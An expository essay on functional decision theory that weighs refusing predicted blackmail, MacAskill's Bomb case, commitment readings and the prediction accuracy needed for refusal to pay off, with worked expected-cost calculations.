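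Soares and Levinstein also argue that CDT agents imagine the wrong alternatives. In their example, Death, who predicts people perfectly, has written down whether he will look for you tomorrow in Damascus or in Aleppo. You die if you are in the city he chose. You value your life at $1,000, and for $1 you can buy a random coin that will pick your city in a way Death cannot predict. You are certain to die without the coin and have an even chance of surviving with it. But on the leading versions of CDT, you treat Death's location as independent of where you go, so whichever city seems safer appears to offer at least an even chance without the coin, worth $500 or more. Buying the coin appears to be worth only $499, so you turn it down. Soares and Levinstein allow that an agent following some other version of CDT might buy it. The example makes it harder to dismiss Fiona's way of imagining alternatives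 as a delusion about controlling the past, though it doesn't show that she is right to refuse blackmail.

The anonymous correspondent granted that FDT is best in advance, but objected that someone who cares about how her own life goes from here should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares replied that anyone able to commit herself should commit now to following FDT in all future problems. He conceded that no argument would move a true CDT agent in a problem that has already begun, because CDT is internally consistent. He addressed his case to people who haven't yet settled on a theory. Schwarz, arguing from the other side, conceded much the same.

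### Choosing whole policies

In the formula above, Fiona chooses one output at a time, such as what to do on receiving this letter. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer her to choose a whole policy, covering everything she might observe. They use the simpler version because the difference doesn't affect their examples, but they note that it matters in some problems with several agents.

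A prisoner's dilemma with labels shows why. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has the copies play each other, telling one that she is the guard and the other that she is the inmate. The guard gets slightly more in every outcome, but the case is otherwise the same as the dilemma with a twin, in which FDT agents cooperate. By the formula, the guard sets her procedure's output for the observation "guard". The inmate's choice is the procedure's output for the observation "inmate", which is a separate variable because a procedure can give different answers to different inputs. The guard therefore holds the inmate's choice fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect because of a trivial difference in labels.

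An agent who chooses whole policies compares "cooperate under either label" with "defect under either label", and prefers the former. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, found a similar fault in his first version and repaired it with the full form of updateless choice. The agent first finds the policy π* with the highest expected utility, ignoring what she has observed. She then does whatever π* prescribes for her observation *o*.

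The repair can matter for threats too. Suppose the blackmailer can curse Fiona and an exact copy of her together, and sends them letters marked "first" and "second". Each victim can save herself by paying, and a single payment is enough to save the blackmailer, so the blackmailer casts the curse if she predicts that at least one victim will pay. If Fiona chooses only for the letter marked "first", and expects the holder of the other letter to pay, she must expect the curse whatever she does, so she pays. The holder of the other letter may reason the same way, and together they lose $2,000. If Fiona instead chooses a policy for both letters at once, she sees that refusing in both cases means that no letters come.

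### Relatives in academic philosophy

Philosophers had come close to this view before 2017. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to an earlier theory by Yudkowsky. They credit Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gauthier with related ideas.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the steps from ordinary commitment to theories of this kind. Nearly everyone agrees that if you learn about Newcomb's problem before the prediction and can bind yourself to leave the $1,000, you should. Schwarz uses "binding" to mean making your later self an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need this ability. You could go further and bind yourself pre-emptively, before knowing that any such problem lies ahead. Schwarz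 says Spohn endorses this. You could then replace the automaton with an agent who deliberately chooses an act because agents who do well are disposed to choose it.

That last move leads to Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, to the cohesive expected utility theory that Meacham considered in 2010, and to FDT. Fisher's agent acts on the disposition that it is best to have. Meacham's agent follows the plan she would have wanted to bind herself to before she had any evidence, so reading a letter gives her no reason to depart from it. Like Fiona, both agents refuse a blackmailer who predicts well.

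Schwarz himself doesn't take that last step. He has some sympathy with the idea that rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, and he accepts that a bound agent would leave the $1,000, but he denies that she would be deciding to leave it. On this view, a rational person facing the curse might end up refusing and dying, but nobody could rationally decide to refuse after receiving the letter. He also doubts that binding oneself in advance is generally beneficial, since that depends on which predictors one meets.

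### Supposing the impossible

Fisher's and Meacham's agents imagine having had a different disposition or plan, as people easily could have. But if Fiona's decision procedure is a mathematical function that outputs "refuse" for a given input, it does so necessarily. When she imagines it outputting "pay", she is imagining something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 being 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that it has no satisfactory account of such reasoning. They could not define an operator for supposing a mathematical falsehood, so their formula takes the graph *G* as given, and they don't know how an agent could work out the graph from observation. Soares and Levinstein add that there is no full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count, which matters because a blackmailer's model of Fiona is never an exact copy.

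Schwarz raised three worries about these suppositions in his referee report on the FDT paper. One is that they may work like the suppositions in proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime will accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona supposes in this way that her procedure outputs "pay", she can conclude anything, including both that the letter comes and that it doesn't.

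Another problem concerns probability. When Fiona supposes that her procedure has a different output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Her probabilities therefore no longer obey the usual laws. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can use a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz notes a further mismatch with the theorem. In blackmail cases, if FDT recommends refusing, no letter comes and the agent never gets to refuse, so Fiona judges the act of refusing by a world in which she doesn't perform it.

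Finally, Schwarz asks how much else changes when Fiona supposes that FDT outputs "pay" for this letter. A supposition about one event at one time is fairly well understood, but "FDT gives this output for this input" has no time or place. Fiona may not be able to hold fixed what FDT outputs for other problems. If she can't, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

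Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unsettled conjectures, some of which must be false, and people manage in everyday life to think about how others would have predicted them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT agents are no better off, since a deterministic agent who imagines acting otherwise is also imagining something impossible. The comparison is not quite even, because Carl can imagine without contradiction a world with a slightly different past in which he acts differently, while no change in the past would give a function a different output.

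*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) helps with parts of this by developing a logic for conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the standard account, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, because nobody can square the circle. Huang and Wen avoid this result by adding worlds where classical logic fails and a selection function that picks out which worlds are relevant to a given supposition. They distinguish these worlds from impossible worlds where classical reasoning still works, such as one where gold has atomic number 50. In a logic like this, not everything follows from an impossibility, which answers Schwarz's worry about round squares. But the user has to supply the selection function. To apply the logic to Fiona, one would already have to know that the relevant impossible world is one in which the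 blackmailer's prediction has changed to match.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristics rather than formal objects. He rebuilds CDT and EDT from structural equations, which describe how each variable is determined by its causes. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. This makes Carl's reasoning precise, but the equations are causal, and Fiona needs one that describes how a prediction depends on a function's output.

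A learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does not need to suppose anything impossible. It faced a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and $10 or nothing in the other, and its policy was the probability of leaving the $1 behind. It consistently found the best policy across a range of predictor accuracies. However, it had full information about the rewards and a model of the world in which they depended on its policy, and specifying that dependence is harder than finding the best policy afterward.

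Schwarz suggested a simpler solution, in which the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". This supposition could be true, since other possible agents do choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that she would then have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts the imagined one instead.

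The objection about impossible suppositions doesn't seem much of an obstacle in the blackmail case. If Fiona had been a different sort of person, the blackmailer would have studied that person and based the prediction on her. The objection has more force for a twin at the far end of the universe, who would have acted the same whatever sort of person Fiona had been. So it is a bigger problem for FDT as a general theory than for the advice to refuse, which Fiona could also reach by comparing dispositions she might really have had. She would still have to answer Schwarz's other complaint, that a comparison in which the letter never came is no use to someone who already has it.

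## Whether certain death overrides the policy

Fiona's defenders judge her refusal partly by worlds in which no letter comes. Her critics reply that she knows the letter has come, and knows for certain that she will live if she pays and die if she refuses. Many people conclude that she should pay, whatever policy she would have chosen yesterday.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns this thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would give her should choose the option that gives her the most. Because she is certain, she doesn't need expected utility or a theory of how to calculate it. MacAskill thinks that every plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he offers a case called Bomb to show that FDT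 does not.

In Bomb, the agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would choose. If the simulation chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left; otherwise she put nothing there. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another choice that somebody has predicted.

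Carl and Eve pay the $100 and take Right. Fiona takes Left, even though she can see the bomb. She reasons that if her procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. MacAskill considers this much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

One could object that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain, in the relevant sense, of anything that is part of her evidence, and that anyone who dislikes this answer can restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain.

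A more useful complaint is that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, as anybody would, and the real agent can find a bomb there only because the predictor made a mistake. A commenter under MacAskill's essay points out that updateless choice then also recommends Right, because the predictor never considered how the agent would react to a bomb. The theories disagree about Bomb only if the simulation saw the bomb too, which is presumably what MacAskill intended.

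### A threat with nobody behind it

The agent's situation in Bomb closely matches the lethal blackmail case, although nobody makes a threat. The predictor makes no demand, has no use for the $100 and is dead.

| | Lethal blackmail | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Price of safety | $1,000 | $100 |
| Result of not paying | The curse kills the agent | The bomb kills the agent |
| What brings the danger about | A prediction that she will pay | A prediction that she will take Right |
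| How she learns of it | A letter | A note, and the sight of the bomb |

One academic defender of FDT replaces the predictor in Bomb with a criminal who encrypts a company's data and charges $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs him money, so he attacks only those he expects to pay. The predictor in Bomb follows the same pattern but has no motive for it. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a critic's version in which a blackmailer picks one victim a year, with a one in a googol (10^100) chance of picking someone who would refuse.

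Bomb has no threatener, which makes it a harder case for FDT than blackmail. A blackmail victim may refuse out of pride or anger, or because she doesn't want a criminal to profit. In Bomb there is nobody to defy and nobody else to protect, so an agent's only reason to take Left is the policy.

Schwarz's victim, who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, faces the same problem with ruin at stake instead of death. FDT agents refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such demands, and Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one. The LessWrong post about the curse makes the same point. It argues that the problem begins after the letter has arrived, which already rules out the worlds without a letter, and nothing the agent does now can change that.

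Another commenter on MacAskill's essay objects that Bomb exploits a known bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they run far greater risks whenever they drive to a shop. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The case is then less lurid, but the theories still differ. Carl pays $100 to avoid the fine, and Fiona takes Left and pays the $1,000. Guaranteed Payoffs applies whether or not death is at stake, so Fiona violates it by losing $900 more than she has to, just as she does by burning.

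### What else the principle forbids

If certainty is what matters, Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker once the driver has brought her to the city. She is certain that she is safe and that paying the driver would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so under the principle she should keep the money. Several of MacAskill's commenters reject the principle for this reason, and one asks whether anyone who followed it could make a credible promise.

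Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, gives an example with a coin. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, putting up $2 against your $1. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, you can demand your $2, but the predictor will pay only if he predicts that you would have paid him had you lost. The bet has no effect on the rest of your life. Someone who pays when she loses can expect to gain

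0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out when she loses, because she is then certain that paying gains her nothing. The predictor foresees this, so she collects nothing when she wins, and the bet is worth nothing to her.

Another example is a suspect's right to silence. If she protests her innocence whenever she is innocent and keeps silent only when she is guilty, her silence reveals her guilt. For silence to protect her when she is guilty, she must also keep silent when she is innocent, even though she knows then that telling the truth would serve her better.

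MacAskill can accept all these examples because he thinks, roughly as Kavka and Parfit do, that it is often good to be a person who pays even though paying is the wrong act. But the examples show that the principle rules out much more than burning to death. Many people who would never take Left would pay the driver, and they cannot justify both choices by appealing to certainty.

Rejecting the principle has a drawback too. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case in which everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years later. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. Waking is very good for you, so FDT implies that you should cut off your leg after thirty years. The blogger finds this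 crazy because you are already awake by then, and cutting off your leg can't make it any more likely that you were woken.

This has the same structure as the hitchhiker's case, in which the agent is rescued first and gives something up afterwards, but far fewer people will want to give up a leg. One difference is that the driver gets $1,000 she was promised, whereas nobody was promised the leg or wants it. So people who favour paying the driver may be moved by fairness or honesty rather than by the value of the policy. If so, their intuition gives FDT little support in Bomb, where the agent owes nobody anything.

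One could also make an exception only for disasters, so that the agent still pays the driver but does not have to accept her own death. Gauthier adopted this middle position after Parfit's Your Fatal Threat, but anyone who knows about the exception can exploit it by threatening a disaster.

### One lost bet

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, denies that taking Left is even bizarre. An agent with that policy had trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than Carl. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now says the bet doesn't look so rational. Vaniver compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, all but one keep both their lives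 and their $100.

These comparisons assume that the odds before the prediction should still guide the agent after she has seen the result. Demski defends this assumption because he thinks a decision problem should come with a way of getting agents into it, which he calls its "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. Bomb includes an error rate, so it also includes the many cases in which Left is empty. If MacAskill had specified only that Left kills and Right costs $100, the problem would be very different for an FDT agent but the same for a CDT or EDT agent.

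MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier odds means ignoring what you have learned. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that, by the earlier odds, you should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that you should use the earlier odds to judge policies, which can depend on what you learn. By those odds, "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "choose avocado whatever happens", so learning about sandwiches is useful to an updateless agent. She departs from ordinary reasoning only in cases like Bomb, where her response to a piece of information affects whether she receives it.

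That deals with the sandwich example, but the comparisons with gambling and flying are still imperfect. The gambler has no decision left to make, and the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash. A passenger who learned this at the gate would go home, and that would be reasonable even though flying is generally safe. Defenders can answer that being willing to go home doesn't make planes crash, whereas being willing to take Right is what usually puts the bomb in Left. Vaniver's coin is a closer match because the loser can still walk away without paying, but being willing to do so would have denied her the bet's benefits.

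The lost-bet reply applies even if the agent is certain that she is real and that the bomb will kill her, because it doesn't depend on her doubting who or where she is. It does require her to let the earlier odds decide what she does now. MacAskill and Schwarz reject that requirement, and the comparison with a gambler who cannot take back his stake gives them no reason to accept it.

### The original or the simulation

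In another reply, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) disputes MacAskill's claim that an FDT agent takes Left knowing for certain that she will burn. The predictor ran a simulation of her that saw everything relevant that she sees. If she could tell that she was the original, the simulation would no longer be a good guide to her choice. So for all she knows, she is the simulation. If the simulation takes Left, nobody burns and the original saves $100.

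The post illustrates this with two identical white rooms. You wake in one of them with no memory of how you got there, and learn that a fair coin decided which one. You may take or leave a box. If the coin came up heads, it contains $10,000, and if it came up tails, it contains a $100 fine. Taking the box is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so you should take it. It would be a mistake to ask whether you should take it given that the coin came up tails, because you have no way of knowing that it did. According to the post, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what the agent should do given that the bomb is real.

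How far this helps depends on how likely she is to be the simulation. Suppose she cares about the original's life and money as if they were her own, and otherwise reasons as Carl does, by the effects of her act. Let *s* be her probability of being the simulation, and let *D* be the value of the original's life in dollars. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the original $100. If she is the original, taking Left saves the $100 fee but costs her *D*. Left is therefore better when

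(1 − *s*) × *D* < $100.

If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, she should take Left only if the original's life is worth less than $200. To justify Left at any sensible value of *D*, she has to be almost sure that she is the simulation, and how sure she should be depends on what she is going to do. If she is someone who takes Left, the original sees a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, so an agent who sees one is almost certainly the simulation. If she is someone who takes Right, the simulation and the original both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. The argument tends to support whichever choice she already expects to make.

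It also needs assumptions about simulations. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) states them for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was right. The simulation must be conscious and unable to tell that it is a simulation, and its payoff must be whatever the original gets.

The post on Bentham's Bulldog attacks two of these. If we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious agent knows that she isn't the simulation. Decision theorists also usually assume that agents are self-interested, so a simulation would care about itself and not about someone else's $100. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw adds that it probably stops existing once it has chosen. A selfish agent can therefore reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated and that Left will burn her if she is real, so she should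 take Right.

That commenter is sympathetic to updateless choice but admits he doesn't know how to answer such an agent. Updateless theories assign utilities to whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in the history is "me", so they cannot represent this kind of selfishness. Another participant objects that the agent would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. The commenter grants this, but notes that she could reply that she made no such commitment and that taking Right is therefore rational for her. The other participant agrees.

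Other defenders argue that the victim can doubt she is real without supposing that she is in a simulation. A reader of Schwarz's blog passed on an argument by a LessWrong user called dxu, who suggests that the person receiving the blackmail may be only the hypothetical victim the blackmailer considers before deciding whether to send the letter. On this argument, if she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

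People who argue about this may be answering different questions. In the discussion under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter explains that readers used to updateless theories don't assume that the scene in Bomb is really happening. If someone asks how you would react to the sky turning green, the "you" in the question sees a green sky, but that doesn't make the sky green. A predictor asks the same sort of question about the bomb, and the answer matters even if no bomb ever exists. This describes prediction well, but MacAskill is asking about a person who is really standing in front of the boxes, and it is hard to see how someone who feels afraid could doubt that she exists.

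If the agent is certain that she is the real one, neither form of the reply can help her, but FDT still recommends Left. A commenter under the 2025 post supposes that the predictor deduced the agent's choice by studying her brain, without simulating her. She then has little reason to think she might be a simulation, yet FDT gives the same advice. Yudkowsky and Soares state their principle without mentioning doubts about being a simulation. Such uncertainty isn't FDT's reason for recommending Left, though it may make the choice feel less strange.

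### Whether the note fits the odds

Some defenders think Bomb contradicts itself. Suppose an agent always does the opposite of what the note predicts. If the predictor always left a truthful note, she would be wrong about this agent every time, but the story says she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. One commenter under the 2025 post calculates that, for her to be as accurate as the story requires, the probability that she leaves a note, multiplied by the probability that the note is truthful, must be below one in a trillion trillion.

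He then considers a predictor who leaves notes at a fixed rate, whatever she predicts. If her notes are almost certain to be true, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when she leaves a note announcing a bomb. An FDT agent would therefore survive, and MacAskill's mistake would be to apply the answer for the version without a note to the version with one.

This reply works against the story as MacAskill wrote it, provided that the predictor must be accurate about every possible agent, however contrary. But the difficulty disappears with a small change to the story, in which the predictor simulates the agent looking at the bomb and the note, and leaves both only if the simulated agent takes Right. The contrary agent takes Left in the simulation, so she finds neither the note nor the bomb unless the predictor makes a very rare mistake. A 2026 retelling of Bomb specifies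 the prediction in nearly this way. FDT recommends Left in the corrected version, even if the agent is certain that she is not a simulation.

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay says that anyone who really faced the bomb should suspect she had been misinformed about the predictor, since that is much more likely than a one in a trillion trillion accident, and should therefore take Right. A sensible person probably would, but this changes the case, because MacAskill stipulates that the agent knows how accurate the predictor is.

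### A commitment that would be dropped

The remaining reply is that the agent cannot benefit from a commitment she would abandon on seeing the bomb. If she would then take Right, an accurate predictor knew that, and her intention to take Left never protected her. The same was true of Fiona and the letter.

This argument assumes that the predictor responds to what the agent would really do, not to what she says or sincerely intends beforehand. On that assumption, the argument is correct, including for an agent who is certain she is real. It rules out the attractive plan of refusing threats until refusing becomes dangerous.

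But it doesn't give her a reason to take Left. Suppose she sees the bomb, changes her mind and takes Right. Then the predictor was right about her. She was never a person who takes Left, and she has lost $100 like everybody else who takes Right. She may be disappointed to learn this about herself, but she hasn't given up any protection, because she never had it. An agent who goes on to take Left did have the protection, but it has just failed, since the bomb is there.

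A defender may say, as one commenter on the lethal blackmail post does, that the second agent is no longer really choosing. She made her choice earlier, when she put herself into a state of mind in which she would not give in. In exchange for safety, she lost the ability to give in now. The commenter notes that this isn't the official FDT view, on which she could give in but won't. This account also concedes to the critics that refusing is, in a sense, a bad decision now.

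### Refusal as keeping a commitment

A post from July 2026 builds on that concession. Its writer proposes that supporters of FDT stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice and call it "commitment theory". Decision theorists would study which choices are rational, while commitment theorists would study how we should bind our future selves to act irrationally. As early as possible, everyone would make a "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who has made it pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left, without believing that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational.

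The writer retells Bomb from the point of view of such a person. She panics and reaches for the Right box, but can't bring herself to betray her past self. After an hour of mourning, she takes Left. The writer thinks people already bind themselves in small ways, as when they tell themselves at night to get up early and then do so. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a bomb is, in the writer's view, an empirical question about psychology.

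This reading removes much of the disagreement. MacAskill already accepts that a causal decision theorist can recommend becoming a person who refuses blackmail, but he calls the refusal itself irrational. Schwarz allows that a bound agent might refuse, but doesn't accept that she would be deciding to do so. If Fiona bound herself so firmly that she can't pay, they can all agree that she will refuse, that binding herself may have been wise, and that no advice can help her now.

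Disagreement remains about people who are still able to pay, such as a victim who never made the great commitment because she had never thought about blackmail. On the commitment reading she should presumably pay, since she has no commitment to keep, whereas under FDT she should still refuse. The post's writer thinks this difference hardly matters in practice, because almost anyone can make the commitment today and almost nobody has already been the subject of a prediction detailed enough for committing late to matter.

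The harder case is a victim who made the commitment but finds, after the letter arrives, that she could break it. Schwarz would tell her to pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to refuse. A commitment theorist who tells her to pay agrees with Schwarz about what to do. If he tells her to refuse because she owes it to her past self, Schwarz can ask why that is a good reason to die over $1,000.

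## How accurate prediction must be before refusal pays

Refusing is the better policy against a blackmailer who predicts perfectly, because a refuser never gets the letter. But a blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes curse a refuser, who then dies, and very few such mistakes are enough to make paying the better policy. Fiona's defenders and critics usually take for granted that refusing was the better policy to begin with, and argue about whether she should keep to it when it is about to kill her.

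### The break-even error rate

Let *c* be the payment, *D* the loss from death in the same units, and *e* the probability that the blackmailer predicts wrongly, whichever kind of target she is dealing with. A target whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only if the blackmailer misjudges her, and then she dies. A target whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever the blackmailer judges her correctly, and then she loses *c*. On average the two policies cost:

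- refusing: *e* × *D*
- paying: (1 − *e*) × *c*

Refusing is cheaper when *eD* < (1 − *e*)*c*, which rearranges to

*e* < *c* / (*c* + *D*).

With a payment of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, the limit is just under 0.1%, so the blackmailer must be right more than 99.9% of the time for refusing to be the better policy. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $990. If the loss *D* is $10,000,000, the limit falls to about 0.01%, and the required accuracy rises to more than 99.99%.

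Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, make nearly the same calculation for Mechanical Blackmail. They assume that the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer but never the reverse, so a payer always loses her $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average. Fiona therefore refuses, even when she knows the letter in her hand is one of the mistakes. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a misprint for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 at the lower rate but $1,100 at the higher one. Schwarz reports that FDT recommends refusing in his own blackmail case, but this is true only if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough, given the amounts at stake.

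Critics like to make the demand trivial, because dying over a dollar looks sillier than dying over $1,000. This also raises the accuracy that FDT requires. A target who could avoid a $1,000,000 loss by paying $1 should refuse only if the predictor errs less than once in a million times. (Bomb passes this test easily, since its predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.)

Bigger demands lower the required accuracy. If a blackmailer would keep coming back until she had taken $10,000, her predictions would need to be right only about 99% of the time for refusal to be the better policy. If giving in were half as bad as dying, the required accuracy would be 67%. The man on Parfit's island, who faces a life of slavery, may be in roughly this position. The required accuracy never falls below 50%, because a target who thinks complying is worse than death will refuse even without a policy of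 refusing.

Newcomb's problem involves the same two sums but requires much less accurate prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that, on the evidential calculation, leaving the $1,000 behind has the higher expected value once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In that problem everyone's million depends on the prediction, so a person who takes both boxes usually loses it. In the curse case, a payer loses $1,000 at most, while a refuser's life depends on the blackmailer predicting correctly.

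### Which mistakes count

Fiona needs to know how often the blackmailer misjudges people who would refuse, and she may learn almost nothing about that from an impressive overall record. If 999 people in 1,000 would pay, a blackmailer who predicts that everyone will pay is right 99.9% of the time but wrong about every refuser. For this reason, *When to take one box, when to take two* separates overall accuracy from accuracy about each kind of chooser.

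The same paper notes that someone facing a predictor who is right 90% of the time might suspect that she is among the 10% of people the predictor gets wrong. This is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. But few people would rather die than hand over $1,000, so someone who would has more reason than most to think she is an exception.

Evidence about refusers would also be hard to collect. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 3,000 refusers in a row whom the blackmailer had judged correctly. A victim is unlikely to have such a record, because refusers whom the blackmailer leaves alone may never learn that she considered them.

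It also matters how the blackmailer makes her predictions. She might predict by category, having noticed that people with mortgages and young children nearly always pay. Her forecasts could then be quite accurate, but they would not depend on Fiona's reasoning. If Fiona's decision procedure had a different output, she would still have the mortgage and the children, and the blackmailer would still send the letter. From Fiona's point of view, this blackmailer is no different from one who doesn't predict at all.

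### Threateners who threaten everyone

Some threateners really don't predict. They may be stupid, drunk or desperate, or they may enjoy making threats. Let *r* be the share of threateners who threaten whatever they expect the target to do, and suppose that all the others predict perfectly. A refuser then meets a threat with probability *r* and dies, which costs her *rD* on average. A payer gets a threat from both kinds and always loses *c*. Refusing is better only if

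*r* < *c* / *D*.

For $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, the limit is one indiscriminate threatener in a thousand. At $10,000,000 it is one in ten thousand.

The two kinds of failure add up. Suppose 0.06% of threateners are indiscriminate and the rest misjudge their targets 0.06% of the time. Either problem alone would leave refusal the better policy when *D* is $1,000,000, but together they give a refuser a 0.12% chance of being cursed. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $1,200, compared with about $1,000 for paying.

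If Fiona can tell the two kinds of threatener apart, she can pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse the others. The calculation applies when their letters look the same. The perfect predictors write only to people who will pay, so any letter a refuser receives must come from someone who would have sent it anyway. A refuser therefore dies only when her policy could not have prevented the threat. Fiona can work this out as she reads the letter, and it seems that she should make an exception and pay. But if she reasoned like this whenever a letter arrived, she would be a payer, and the perfect predictors would write to her as well.

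Fiona's own doubts have the same effect as indiscriminate threateners. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the blackmailer is only pretending to predict, she should treat *r* as 1% and therefore pay. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds some of this caution into the theory. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends and treats that as the default, which in a blackmail case is to pay. It then looks for a match between its own reasoning and the predictor's that is likely to be real.

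### The bear

Refusing the curse is such a demanding policy because the agent would lose so little by giving in. In a case from online discussion of FDT, the agent risks death whether it gives in or refuses.

An emperor likes to watch his bear hunt people, and you are his prisoner. If you run, you have a 25% chance of tiring the bear out and escaping. Prisoners who won't run spoil the bear's training, so the emperor would rather let them go. You tell him that if he releases the bear, you will stand still and let it kill you. The emperor judges from people's faces whether they mean what they say, and he is right 99% of the time. He decides you are bluffing and opens the cage.

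In Schelling's sense, the prisoner is the one making a threat, since he proposes to give up his chance of escape to spoil the emperor's enjoyment. But he faces the same choice between policies as Fiona. A prisoner who really would stand still has a 1% risk of death, because he dies only if the emperor misreads him. If he would run instead, the emperor detects the bluff 99% of the time and the bear then catches him three times out of four, so his risk is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 74%.

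If the emperor's accuracy is *a*, standing still carries a risk of 1 − *a* and running a risk of 0.75*a*. Standing still is the safer policy when

1 − *a* < 0.75*a*, that is, when *a* is above about 57%.

This result doesn't require putting a dollar value on life, because both policies risk the same thing, the agent's life. The same formula applies to the curse. If death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, paying $1,000 is as bad as a 0.1% risk of death, whereas running from the bear carries a 75% risk. The worse it is to give in, the more often predictions can be wrong before refusal becomes the worse policy.

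Once the bear is loose, running is better because it gives the prisoner a one-in-four chance of survival, while standing still gives him none. Carl and Eve would run, but Fiona would stand still, since 99% accuracy is far more than her policy needs. The bear is a harder test for FDT's critics than the curse, because the policy they would have her abandon was so clearly good. It is no easier than the curse for her defenders, who have to argue that she should let the bear kill her when running might save her.

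The emperor's verdict is also evidence about what the prisoner will do. If the prisoner had thought himself equally likely to run or stand, he should now think it 99% likely that he will run. Even a prisoner who had been sure of his courage now has reason to doubt it.

### How well people predict each other

The emperor's 99% accuracy is fictional. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They averaged 54% accuracy, just short of the 57% that would make standing still the better policy. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

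Suppose the emperor were no better than these judges. He would disbelieve an honest prisoner 39% of the time, so a policy of standing still would carry a 39% risk of death. He would catch a bluffing prisoner 47% of the time, and the bear would kill three-quarters of those caught, so a policy of running would be slightly safer, with a risk of about 35%.

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, an algorithm was right 67% of the time, while unaided judges were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. If the emperor could predict with 67% accuracy in both directions, standing still would clearly be the better policy, but that accuracy would be too low to justify refusing the curse.

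| Predictor's accuracy | Curse: average cost of refusing | Curse: average cost of paying | Bear: risk from standing still | Bear: risk from running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | $460,000 | $540 | 46% | 41% |
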